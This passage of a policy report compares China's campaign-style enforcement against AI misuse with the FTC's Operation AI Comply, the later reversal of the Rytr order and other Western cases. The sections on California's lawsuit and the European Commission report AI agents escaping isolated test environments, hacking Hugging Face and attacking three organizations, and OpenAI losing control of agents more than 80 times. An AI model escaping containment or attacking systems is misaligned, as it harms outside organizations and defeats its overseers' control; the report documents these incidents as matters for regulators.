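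Deterrence is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with companies that did not expect enforcement, and there are very few of those during a national campaign. Researchers with monthly test results could have used Beijing's local campaign to compare platforms under the city's internet office with platforms under Shanghai's, before and after March 2026. But they would have had only until the end of April, when the national campaign began, and Shanghai's platforms may already have seen Beijing's campaign as a warning.

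### Few fines and masked names

The CAC's summary of the first phase of 2026 does not mention fines. Its summary of the second phase mentions them once, listing them with warnings, removal and closure as measures the authorities may take against sites and apps that refuse to correct violations. Neither summary gives the amount of a fine or cites a penalty decision.

The second summary describes seven groups of typical cases. Some accounts used AI to rewrite classics such as *Journey to the West* with lurid plots. Others faked disaster scenes and rescues, made public figures appear to dance suggestively or kiss, or published videos of pregnant children. One group advertised software that runs social media accounts automatically while posing as a real person. The last group consists of platforms whose AI agents had sexual content in their cover images, profiles and conversations.

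The CAC replaced part of every name with asterisks, including the platforms' names. It said only that the accounts had been dealt with "lawfully and contractually", so platforms probably closed many of them under their user agreements, as in the tipping campaign. Masking names protects people who may have had no chance to respond, but outsiders cannot check whether the same operators have come back, and competitors cannot look up what a particular company did wrong, as they could after the Alibaba decision.

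The CAC did print the full names of some companies it praised. In its first summary, it credited DeepSeek with screening its training data for malicious samples, and MiniMax (稀宇), another AI developer, with blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software.

The summaries list no fines, but regulators may still have imposed some. Local offices can publish penalties separately, and other agencies also punish AI companies. In September 2025, for example, the law firm Merits & Tree listed a police penalty against an AI company that had processed sensitive personal information without first assessing the privacy risks. In the campaigns, though, officials seem to have relied mainly on rectification and removal, as they did with mobile apps. 朱 and 吕 write that filing is no longer a duty only on paper. As evidence they cite the campaign's totals and the inspection that ended in an order to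 correct, but no fine.

### What outlasted the campaigns

App-store checks are the change most likely to last. During the first phase of 2026, Huawei added a check of filing and labels to its store's review of new apps. By the end of the second phase, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had also tightened their entry rules, and the stores were retesting samples of their existing apps. Pi and colleagues report that some stores had begun to ask for a registration number even earlier. A store can easily check a number, and a developer without one can't reach the store's users. But the checks don't cover websites that users open in a browser or AI agents inside a large platform.

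Platforms also built or improved detection systems. Douyin, Weibo, Bilibili and others expanded the databases of faces, voices and known violations that they check new uploads against. Alibaba improved its matching of digital fingerprints, and the AI developer Zhipu built a system to catch users who disguise a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. Such systems are expensive to build, so companies are unlikely to scrap them. But they may use them less strictly after a campaign ends, just as coal plants kept their scrubbers but ran them less after the inspectors left, and people outside the company might not notice.

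Reporting channels need less technology, but someone has to read the reports. Xiaohongshu and Bilibili opened channels for reporting harmful AI content in 2025, and the CAC set up a section for complaints about AI in 2026. Cases like Trip.com and the birthday cake began with complaints, so a permanent channel could supply leads for routine enforcement. The CAC presented its section as part of the campaign and did not say in either summary whether the section would stay open.

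The filing system runs whether or not there is a campaign. The CAC publishes new totals every two months, which contain the best available hint that the 2026 campaign changed conduct. The figures below come from 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| 2026 | New filings | New registrations |
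|---|---|---|
| May and June (first phase) | 120 | 68 |
| July and August (second phase) | 124 | 133 |
| September and October (after the campaign) | 133 | 224 |

New filings hardly changed, while new registrations more than tripled. This would fit a campaign that mainly reached companies that used a filed model and thought they had nothing to register, allowing for the time local offices need to process applications. The increase could also reflect a growing number of AI products, or local offices working through a backlog. A campaign effect should fade over the following year unless the stores' checks sustain it, whereas market growth should continue.

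Companies completed 802 filings and registrations in those six months, while the CAC handled 14,000 products in the first phase alone. Many of those products probably had other faults, such as missing labels, and some were agents that may not have needed their own registration. An unknown number of the products that did need one closed, and others may still be operating without one.

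## Legal reforms meant to make enforcement routine

While the CAC was running its campaigns against AI misuse, other parts of the Chinese government were tightening the rules on how officials may inspect and punish companies. Reforms between 2021 and 2026 limited inspections, standardized fines and gave local governments more power to correct their own agencies. But most of the reforms deal with formal penalties, while campaigns against internet companies depend mainly on other measures.

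### Law as a way to control officials

The reforms are part of what scholars call rule by law. The party uses law to govern the country and discipline its officials, but the law does not stand above the party. Article 3 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, states that cybersecurity work "upholds the leadership" of the party.

The State Council's *行政执法监督条例* (2025) sets national rules for supervising administrative enforcement. Local justice departments must check whether an agency's penalties are lawful and whether the agency carries out the major decisions on enforcement made by the party's Central Committee and the State Council. An official can therefore get into trouble for imposing an arbitrary fine or for neglecting a campaign.

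Leaders who launch campaigns have good reason to want predictable officials, because they cannot run a campaign on every subject and an official with wide discretion can use it to raise money for the county or to favour a friend. A published scale of penalties makes such abuse easier to catch, because a superior can compare the case file with the scale without knowing much about the company. In 2022 the State Council's General Office admitted in *国务院办公厅关于进一步规范行政裁量权基准制定和管理工作的意见* that some penalties were far too light or too heavy and that similar cases had different outcomes.

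Leaders also want private companies to invest. At a State Council Information Office press conference in May 2025, Wang Zhenjiang, a vice-minister of justice, said that private companies had trouble competing fairly, raising money and protecting their rights. He argued that the party's policies on private business therefore needed to become law.

### New duties in penalty cases

Legislators revised the Administrative Penalty Law in January 2021, and the later reforms build on it. The law sets the steps of a penalty case and requires an agency to publish any scale it uses to set penalties, along with penalty decisions that have a certain social impact. Superiors may not evaluate officials by how much they collect in fines. A company is not penalised if it can prove it was not at fault, and a serious and obvious breach of procedure makes a penalty void. A company can raise such failings by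 the agency in its defence, and later when it applies for reconsideration or sues.

According to Chen (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, the CAC adapted these requirements to its own work in procedure rules that took effect on 1 June 2023. MIIT's equivalent rules followed three months later. The CAC's earlier rules covered only online content, but the lawyers 王 and 赵 noted in *《网信部门行政执法程序规定(征求意见稿)》需关注的9个问题* that the CAC now also enforced rules on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. They thought the CAC's 2022 draft of the procedure rules might signal the start of routine enforcement.

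Their guide shows why jurisdiction matters to an internet company. Under the draft, a cyberspace office could take a case if the platform's operator, servers or users were in its area. For a popular app, that could mean almost any office in China. The first office to open a case would normally keep it. Only the authority that issued a licence could revoke it. A company that thinks the wrong office is investigating can object during the investigation or at a hearing, and again in reconsideration or in court.

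DigiChina judged that the CAC's 2022 drafts, which proposed higher fines among other things, would "both strengthen and nominally constrain" the agency's enforcement authority. The constraint does seem nominal, because the CAC wrote the procedure for its own officers, and a company that wants to enforce it has to challenge a regulator it will soon have to deal with again.

### Fewer visits to companies

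In January 2025 the State Council's General Office published limits on inspections of businesses. Agencies must announce what they inspect and set a yearly limit on ordinary visits to the same company. An officer needs approval before a visit, and may not go in person if a document check or remote monitoring would be enough. Visits that follow a complaint are exempt from the yearly limit. Agencies may still carry out special inspections, which are often part of a campaign, but only under an approved plan with a defined scope and period.

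A company can turn away an inspector who does not show an enforcement certificate. If an inspector has the right papers but comes too often, the company can only complain to the agency's supervisors.

The Private Economy Promotion Law took effect on 20 May 2025. It requires penalties for private companies to follow the same principles as those for other companies and to be proportionate to the violation. It also bars officials from pursuing companies in other regions for economic gain, as when police or regulators travel to another province to seize a company's money. A company can still complain, apply for reconsideration or sue, but the law adds little to these existing options.

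These measures help a factory or a restaurant more than an app developer. Testers in the app privacy campaigns never visited the developer, since they could download the product. A rule that favours remote checks over visits therefore does not change how apps are tested.

### How a CAC office would set a fine

The CAC's rules on penalty discretion, in force since 1 August 2025, are the most direct attempt to make its fines predictable. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China adopted regulations* (2025), an office must choose among five levels: no penalty, reduced, lenient, ordinary and severe. It must consider the nature and consequences of the violation, the company's fault and the effect on society. It must also tell the company its reasons and the standard it used. The office can depart from the standard if applying it would be unfair, but only with approval.

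The People's Bank of China (2024), in *中国人民银行行政处罚裁量基准适用规定*, uses the same five levels and distinguishes "reduced" from "lenient" penalties. A reduced penalty is below the legal minimum or leaves out one of the penalties that the law prescribes, while a lenient one stays within the legal range, near the bottom.

Local cyberspace offices may add detail to the CAC's penalty scale, and higher offices check their work through inspections and case reviews, according to MLex's *China sets new administrative penalty benchmarks for Internet regulators* (2025). Violations that always call for a severe penalty include serious harm to the security of online content, networks or data, and serious breaches of the rules on personal information or minors, according to 环球网.

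Offices use the discretion rules to decide where in a range to set a fine, but the range comes from another law. Legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, raising many fines and dividing them into stages. According to 央视新闻 (2026), the state broadcaster's news service, a new Article 73 confirms that the Administrative Penalty Law's grounds for lighter penalties also apply.

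A provincial cyberspace office might find that a company running a photo-editing app has kept its network logs for only one month. The law requires the company to keep them for at least six months so that investigators can trace an attack. The office would then have to work out the fine.

1. **Find the legal range.** Under Article 61 of the amended law, the office orders the company to correct the violation and gives it a warning. It may add a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. If the company refuses to correct the violation, or if the violation harms network security, the fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $73,000). The managers and staff directly responsible then pay 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each.
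2. **Check whether a fine is necessary.** A company that has broken the rule for the first time, caused little harm and corrected the violation promptly may escape a penalty. This company ignored the deadline, so the higher range applies.
3. **Choose the level.** The office looks for reasons to go up or down, such as cooperation with the investigators or an earlier violation.
4. **Calculate the amount.** The office divides the range into bands and sets a figure within the right one.

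The Finance Ministry's guidance for its own offices shows how the last step can work. According to Legal Daily's *明确不予处罚从重处罚等裁量阶次* (2026), an office must divide a range into at least three bands. In principle, the lowest band may cover no more than the bottom 40 percent of the range, and the highest may begin no lower than the 60 percent mark. If the CAC's office used the same marks, the calculation would be:

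top of the lowest band = 50,000 + 0.4 × (500,000 − 50,000) = 230,000 yuan

bottom of the highest band = 50,000 + 0.6 × (500,000 − 50,000) = 320,000 yuan

| What the office finds after the missed deadline | Level | Fine (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| The company repaired all the harm before the office decided | Reduced | Under 50,000 |
| The company repaired some of the harm | Lenient | 50,000 to 230,000 |
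| Nothing that changes the level | Ordinary | 230,000 to 320,000 |
| The company had broken the same rule before | Severe | 320,000 to 500,000 |

The bands are illustrative, because the CAC may put its dividing lines elsewhere. The distinction between the first two rows comes from SAMR's new discretion rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027. According to 中国之声's *市场监管行政处罚裁量新规发布* (2026), when two circumstances are about equally important, SAMR's officers should add them together if they point the same way and treat them as cancelling out if they point in opposite directions. An earlier violation and full cooperation would therefore put the photo company back in the ordinary band.

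The amendment raised this fine fivefold. The Beijing police's *网络安全管理行政处罚裁量基准*, a penalty scale based on the old law, gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for the same refusal and divides that range at 50,000.

In the ordinary band, the company can now predict its fine to within 90,000 yuan. The office still has a good deal of discretion in other choices. If it decides that the violation caused a large data leak, the range becomes 500,000 to 2 million yuan. It can also have the app removed from the stores, and there is no published scale for how long a removal lasts.

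SAMR's rules go further in some respects. Legal Daily reports that they turn earlier guidance into a binding ministry rule. Officers must explain in the penalty decision how they applied the penalty scale, and the office's leaders must discuss any change from a lenient penalty to a reduced one. SAMR also defined a first violation, which local offices had interpreted differently, as the first of its kind in two years, or in five if the violation endangered health or financial security and caused harm. SAMR plans to build the scales into officers' case software, which should make unusual fines easier to notice.

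### Who corrects the officials

A company in dispute with an agency could already apply for reconsideration or go to court. The supervision regulations, which took effect on 1 February 2026, add a check that does not depend on the company challenging the agency. A county's justice bureau supervises the other agencies of the county government, and higher levels have the same arrangement. These supervisors look for abuses such as fines used in place of regulation, enforcement for profit, and arbitrary inspections and seizures.

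If an agency fails to act, the bureau sends it a letter telling it to act. If a decision is unlawful or clearly improper, the bureau issues an opinion telling the agency to correct it. If the problem is major or the agency ignores the bureau, the bureau asks the county government to issue a binding decision. The bureau can also name the agency publicly and recommend that an official lose the right to enforce the law.

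Most of this depends on the local government's willingness to discipline itself. The bureau belongs to the same county government as the agencies it supervises, and that government makes the final decision. A county that needs the money from fines would have to give up revenue to rule against an agency. A company can report an abuse through a hotline or a channel for businesses, but the regulations give it no right to a reply. If the dispute qualifies for reconsideration or a lawsuit, the bureau must direct the company to that procedure, and it does not intervene in a case that has already begun.

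Local cyberspace offices are even harder to supervise, because they are also offices of the local party committee and a justice bureau will probably hesitate to correct them.

The regulations are meant to make enforcement routine, but they still provide for campaigns. Provincial and national supervisors may carry out "special supervision" of a particular problem, following the decisions of central leaders, under a work plan that sets priorities and a schedule.

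### A campaign against arbitrary enforcement

In March 2025, the government launched a national campaign, led by the Ministry of Justice, against officials who abused their power over businesses. Its targets included excessive inspections, arbitrary fines and enforcement for profit (Cui, 2025, *Campaign seeks to rectify dubious enforcement*). Hu Weilie, a vice-minister of justice, called such problems "widespread" and said they caused serious harm. The State Council had set limits on inspections two months earlier, but the government apparently did not expect local offices to follow them without pressure.

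Yang (2025) reported in *Efforts intensified to ease business issues* that by December the campaign had corrected 54,000 cases and helped companies recover 28.92 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion). That averages about 536,000 yuan per case. Officials had also revised or abolished more than 10,000 policy documents, many of them local. These changes may well matter more in the long run than the refunds, because a bad local rule keeps causing new disputes after individual ones are settled.

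Other institutions ran their own parts of the campaign:

- Prosecutors handled more than 19,000 cases of unlawful enforcement against businesses between March and December 2025, according to China Daily's *Judicial oversight safeguards businesses* (2026).
- The police corrected 57,000 problems and released 8.98 billion yuan from frozen accounts, as 冀 (2026), in *公安部:累计查纠涉企执法问题5.7万个 解除查封财物价值13.8亿元*, reported. They also built a national system that records every case in which police pursue a business in another province.
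- Courts corrected 367 problems such as heavy fines for minor violations, according to GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2026).

These figures may overlap, so they cannot simply be added together.

By early June 2026 the campaign had received a total of 66,000 tip-offs and recovered 30.7 billion yuan for companies, according to *China curbs excessive policing of enterprises* (Yang, 2026). Companies had therefore recovered about 3.2 billion yuan a month until December, but only about 0.3 billion a month afterwards. The supervisors may have settled the largest old cases first, or fewer abuses may have been left to correct. But the slowdown is also consistent with local officials having worked hardest while the campaign was new.

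Inspections fell by 34 percent from a year earlier, and inspectors found problems on a larger share of their visits. This suggests that they dropped many pointless visits. They may also have dropped some useful ones, since a local office that knows its superiors want fewer inspections has a reason to skip a difficult one. As with the CAC's campaigns, the totals do not measure how much abuse remains.

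*Reflections on China's campaign-style environmental governance and the way forward* describes how local governments closed polluting sites during campaigns and then took the blame for closing them indiscriminately. A campaign against abusive enforcement could lead to local officials being blamed in the same way, since higher authorities ordered some of the inspections that companies resent.

### What Chinese scholars want instead

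Legal scholars in China mostly criticize campaigns for their effects on individual cases. Yin Peipei's *网络安全行政处罚的归责原则* (2018) examines penalties for platforms that carried illegal content. On Yin's reading of the original Cybersecurity Law, a platform has to act once it discovers such content, so an agency may punish it only if it was at fault. Yin argues that in practice penalties were arbitrary because agencies, which were used to campaigns and cared most about keeping order, did not ask what the platform had known. Yin proposes making the test of fault depend on the type of information.

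Yin does not call for an end to all campaigns, but agencies that followed this advice could hardly punish platforms on the scale of a Qinglang campaign, because each penalty would require evidence of what a particular platform knew. The 2021 Administrative Penalty Law only partly met the objection. It lets a company avoid a penalty if the company was not at fault, but the company has to prove that it was not.

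Other scholars would keep campaigns but regulate them. Xiang Miao (2024), in *运动式治理*, regards them as a useful response when the ordinary bureaucracy fails or works badly, and thinks developed countries could use them too. But in Xiang's view, campaigns go wrong when each level of government raises the target it receives before passing it down, and when officials lose sight of the original purpose. Xiang therefore wants legal limits on a campaign's goals, methods and procedures. The provision on "special supervision" comes fairly close to this, since it requires a written plan and the approval of the government at that level. It limits how supervisors run a campaign but not which goals leaders may choose.

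Defenders of official policy tend to see campaigns and law as compatible. Zhuang, the CAC's director, wants more of both. Zou Xuegeng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, defended the amended Cybersecurity Law in the party newspaper *Guangming Daily*. In *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (translated by Cowhig, 2026), Zou argues that the law treats AI neither as a risk to contain nor as a privileged field exempt from regulation. He presents the amendment as the next step in regulation, turning earlier rules on synthetic media and generative AI into statute. On this view, regulators try out a policy in flexible rules and legislators make it permanent once it works. The tipping rules of April 2026 developed in a similar way. The argument is weaker as a defence of campaigns, because companies are subject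 to the experimental policy before anyone writes down its limits.

Xiang's position seems the most realistic of these. But Yin identifies the more serious problem, because even a well-planned campaign can punish a company that did nothing wrong.

### Whether enforcement has become more routine

Companies challenge ordinary decisions through reconsideration, a review conducted inside the government. Reviewers concluded 39,800 cases involving businesses in 2023, and companies recovered nearly 10.4 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China advances enterprise-related administrative review to improve business environment* (2024). Reviewers handled more than 1.11 million cases of all kinds in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China makes headway in administration of justice in 2025* (2026). This route existed before most of the reforms and does not depend on campaigns.

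Courts have played a much smaller part, making 367 corrections, fewer than one for every hundred cases that the Ministry of Justice's campaign had corrected by December 2025. The two counts measure different things, but the gap is so large that courts were clearly not the main restraint on officials. Most companies got their money back because a higher level of government, or another arm of the state, put pressure on the office that had taken it. This is roughly how rule by law is meant to work, but it also means that a company's protection depends on how much its complaint interests higher officials.

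These totals do not show how often companies challenged an internet regulator. Alibaba waived its right to a hearing even with several billion dollars at stake, and smaller platforms have less reason to think they would win.

Companies can read why SAMR fined Alibaba in its published decision, and from 2027 SAMR's decisions should also explain how its officers applied the penalty scale. Companies have much less to read about the CAC's 2026 AI campaign, because the duty to publish covers only penalty decisions, and there may be none when a platform closes an account under its own user agreement.

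The same gap explains why the CAC's discretion rules have hardly affected its campaigns. The rules took effect on 1 August 2025. Seven weeks later the CAC announced a two-month campaign against posts that stirred up conflict or expressed "world-weariness". The next day it said it would act against ByteDance's news app Jinri Toutiao and Alibaba's UCWeb, according to AFP's *China penalises ByteDance and Alibaba platforms in content crackdown* (2025). The campaign on livestream tipping began a month after that. The CAC could do all this without breaking the rules, because their five levels of penalty do not restrict the interviews, orders to correct and removals by platforms that it relies on. Stricter rules on fines may make these quicker measures more attractive.

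In late 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against "chaos" in online discussion of the car industry, partly to protect carmakers' reputations. According to Bird & Bird, the conduct it publicized in November and December included compiling negative information about car companies and "distorting" their published financial statements. The CAC reported that the accounts responsible had been closed or faced other measures. An analyst who criticizes a carmaker's finances cannot look up where criticism becomes distortion. If the platform closes the analyst's account under its user agreement, the analyst has no penalty decision to appeal and would have to sue the platform.

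## Western enforcement sweeps: the FTC's Operation AI Comply and later cases

To stop a company's conduct, an American regulator usually has to name the company, accuse it of breaking a particular law and, if the company contests the accusation, prove it before a judge. In an enforcement sweep, an agency announces several separate cases on one theme at once, hoping to deter other companies.

On 25 September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, announced Operation AI Comply, a sweep against five businesses that sold AI tools or used the promise of AI to attract customers. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The FTC relied mainly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost any kind of business.

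### Five cases and how they ended

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the chatbot did legal work as well as a human lawyer, and had hired no lawyers. DoNotPay also claimed that one feature could find hundreds of kinds of legal violation on a small business's website using only the customer's email address. The company agreed to settle before the announcement. It has to pay $193,000, tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the case, and stop advertising its service as equal to a lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC made the order final in January 2025, after receiving five public comments.

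Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine ran a much older kind of scheme, and FTC staff called the three cases "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to the law firm Reed Smith. The companies charged some customers tens of thousands of dollars or more for online shops and promised that AI tools would help bring in a large income. FBA Machine was previously called Passive Scaling, and its owner relaunched it under the new name after customers demanded refunds and sued.

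The FTC sued each of the three in a different federal court. It also accused Ascend and Empire Builders of violating the Business Opportunity Rule, which governs what sellers of such schemes must disclose, and a 2016 law against contract terms that stop customers from posting bad reviews. The rule matters because, since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the FTC has generally had to prove a rule violation to win refunds directly from a federal court.

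Judges temporarily halted all three businesses and appointed receivers to run them. None of the cases went to trial. Empire Builders and its owner settled under the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025). They neither admitted nor denied the allegations, gave up their right to appeal, and surrendered a rental property, four Rolex watches and the balances of more than a dozen financial accounts.

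Rytr's case differed from the others because the FTC did not accuse the company of lying to its own customers. Since 2021, Rytr had sold an AI writing assistant that could, among other things, write customer reviews. The FTC alleged that these reviews contained details the user had never supplied, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. Its two legal claims were that Rytr gave others the means to deceive shoppers, and that flooding the market with fake reviews was unfair to shoppers and honest competitors. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service for writing reviews. The commissioners voted 3–2 to bring this case and 5–0 to bring each of the other four.

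| Business | Main accusation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | False claims about a "robot lawyer" | Settled at once; $193,000 and limits on advertising |
| Rytr | A tool for writing fake reviews | Settled at once; ban on review writing, set aside in December 2025 |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | False promises of income | Sued, then settled in May 2025; $9.8 million judgment and a permanent ban |
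| FBA Machine | False guarantees of income | Sued, then settled in July 2025; $15.7 million judgment and a permanent ban |
| Ascend Ecom | False promises of income | Sued, then settled in mid-2025; $25 million judgment and a permanent ban |

The bans cover the sale of business opportunities. The FTC (2025) filed the Ascend settlement in June, and Midpage's *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc* (2025) dates the court's approval to August. BABL AI's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* is the source for the month of the FBA Machine settlement.

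The five cases nominally brought in about $50.7 million. The amount collected will be smaller because the three storefront businesses could not pay in full and their settlements suspend part of each judgment. If the owners lied about their finances, they will owe the full judgments, as the FTC warned Ascend's owners.

### How the FTC undid the Rytr order

The FTC's Democratic majority made the Rytr order final on 16 December 2024, five weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, his administration told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the Rytr order aside. The law blog Inside Privacy described this as the agency's first action under the plan.

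By then the five-member commission had only two members, the Republicans Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) noted. Trump had dismissed the two Democrats in March. Ferguson, now the chairman, had voted against the Rytr case from the start.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* runs to six pages, most of them legal argument. It lists three situations in which a company is liable for giving others the means to deceive:

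- It supplies the deceptive marketing material itself.
- Its product is inherently deceptive, with no legitimate use.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

Ferguson and Meador found that the complaint against Rytr described none of these. A customer could use the tool to draft an honest review and then edit it. The complaint mentioned subscribers who generated huge numbers of reviews, but did not allege that Rytr knew of any unlawful use, or even that anyone had published the reviews. The unfairness claim also failed. It requires substantial harm to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs, and the complaint offered no evidence of harm.

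No court ruled on the dispute. The point about knowledge is strong, and Ferguson did not invent it to suit the White House, since he had made it in his dissent 15 months earlier. His comparison of Rytr's tool to pencils, paper and typewriters is less convincing, because the tool had a setting for customer testimonials.

Before changing an order, the FTC must normally tell the company what it proposes and why, and give it 30 days to answer. Rytr agreed to the change and waived this step. This made the process smooth, but it did not require anyone to represent shoppers who might read false reviews. The FTC had taken public comment on the original settlement for 30 days, but the reversal order does not mention a comment period.

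This suggests that legal process restrains some reversals much more than others. If a new majority had wanted harsher terms for Rytr, the company could have contested the facts and later gone to court. But when a regulator and a company agree to drop a restriction, the party that would usually challenge the regulator has no reason to.

The process did affect how the FTC reversed the order. The White House's instruction covered every FTC order, but the agency still had to reopen this one individually and explain its mistake in public. It also cited the DoNotPay order with approval, so companies could see that false claims about AI were still illegal. The Politburo gave Chinese platforms no such explanation when it promised "normalized" supervision in 2022.

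### The sweep beside a Chinese campaign

The CAC's 2026 campaign against AI misuse is the closest Chinese equivalent, since it also dealt with harmful uses of AI that existing rules already covered.

| | Operation AI Comply | CAC campaign, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the priority | The FTC's leaders, with a vote on each case | The CAC, by national notice |
| Number of targets | Five businesses | Over 14,000 products in the first phase alone |
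| Speed | About 3 to 13 months from announcement or lawsuit to final terms | Four months for the whole campaign |
| Sanctions | Payments, bans, limits on advertising | Mostly orders to correct, removals and closed accounts |
| Evidence | A published complaint against each business | Short case summaries for a few targets |
| Appeal | Through the courts, though all five settled | Often unclear, especially if a platform closed the account |
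| Publicity | Full names, votes and dissents | Totals, and examples with masked names |
| Afterwards | Lasting orders, one of them set aside | Stricter app-store checks and further local enforcement |

The row on speed makes the FTC look faster than it was. Ascend, FBA Machine and Rytr had all been selling since 2021, so about three years passed before the agency acted. A Chinese campaign can also start years late, but it then reaches thousands of products in weeks. The FTC brought five cases, so to influence other companies it had to rely on them reading the complaints.

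American defendants have a better right of appeal than most targets of the Chinese campaign, but they do not always use it. A business in receivership with frozen assets has little money for litigation, and all five defendants settled, much as Alibaba did not contest its fine. But the FTC had to persuade a judge to halt the three storefront businesses, while a Chinese platform can close an account without going to court.

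The FTC also leaves a more detailed public record than the CAC. The complaint against Rytr, the dissents and the order that reversed the decision are all public and name the company, while the CAC's masked examples give much less information. However, the CAC's campaign changed how app stores check new products, whereas Operation AI Comply gave no private company a continuing duty to inspect others.

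Neither agency measured how much of the conduct remained. Similar schemes continued in the United States. Six months after the sweep, the FTC sued Click Profit, another business that sold online shops. In January 2026, the FTC settled with Growth Cave, which sold business opportunities and credit repair and had allegedly cost its customers nearly $50 million.

### California sues OpenAI

Operation AI Comply dealt mostly with small companies and ordinary fraud. The largest AI developers faced legal pressure in 2026 through individual cases. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an environment meant to be isolated and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

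California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco, less than four months after OpenAI's disclosure. SAMR investigated and fined Alibaba in about the same time, whereas Bonta had only begun a court case.

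The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two broad state laws, one prohibiting unfair business practices and another letting officials act against public nuisances, which harm or endanger the community. Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. He says OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were getting out, and later admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents over 80 times during testing.

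Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. No court has yet tested either side's account.

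The dispute over cooperation shows a weakness of the case-by-case method. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, he had to sue before knowing how many incidents there had been or how serious they were. The CAC had Didi's app removed from stores before announcing any findings, whereas OpenAI can keep operating while it defends itself. Letting it operate is fairer to a company that may be innocent, but riskier if the allegations are true and similar tests continue.

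### The European Commission questions two companies

The European Commission can act under a law written for AI. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, which include being transparent and reducing serious risks. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents. Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

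As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. It told Bloomberg that it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. SAMR fined Alibaba and Meituan at roughly the European maximum rate, but it counted only their sales in China.

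The Commission may not get that far, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission fines either company, a court will probably have to decide whether the exemption covers such incidents, and its answer would apply to every other developer that tests models in Europe.

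### Whether a sweep is a campaign

Benjamin van Rooij's work on campaign enforcement covers Western governments as well as China, so it is reasonable to ask whether an FTC sweep is also a campaign. The best evidence that it is comes from how the FTC presented the five cases in Operation AI Comply. It gave them a name, a logo and a message from its chair, much as a Chinese regulator announces a drive and publishes model cases. Three of the five could just as easily have been presented as business-opportunity fraud, but by labeling them as AI cases the FTC showed the rest of the industry what it cared about that year.

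Despite its name, Operation AI Comply looks quite different from a Chinese enforcement campaign. It had no end date that a company could wait for, and there is little sign that the FTC moved staff from other work to carry it out. The FTC had sued FBA Machine three months before the announcement, and DoNotPay and Rytr had already negotiated their settlements. The FTC grouped cases that were ready, whereas SAMR searched nationwide for ghost kitchens.

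A campaign with thousands of targets also leaves little time for each, whereas the FTC's commissioners voted separately on every complaint and disagreed about one. A sweep therefore resembles a campaign mainly in its publicity. The Belgian police's announced radar checks were closer to a campaign because they concentrated inspections as well as press coverage.

### Politics in American enforcement

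The Rytr case alone is strong evidence that Western enforcement is neither steady nor free of politics. The commissioners split along party lines, a president removed two of them, and the remaining members withdrew the order after the White House had asked for a review. Even a routine fraud settlement can carry a political message. When the FTC announced the Growth Cave settlement, its consumer protection director credited the "Trump-Vance FTC" with making fraud a priority.

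Enforcement has not been especially steady either. The FTC long averaged about two children's privacy cases a year, so most app developers had little to fear, and companies like Ascend operated for years before anyone stopped them.

There is also good evidence on the other side. Khan's FTC began the three storefront cases, and her successors finished them. The commission approved all three settlements, including the one with Empire Builders, by votes of 3–0. The new leadership then brought similar cases. Political influence was strongest where the law was least settled. The change of president altered the treatment of an AI tool that might help others deceive, which was already the disputed part of the sweep, but it did not spare businesses that had lied to their customers.

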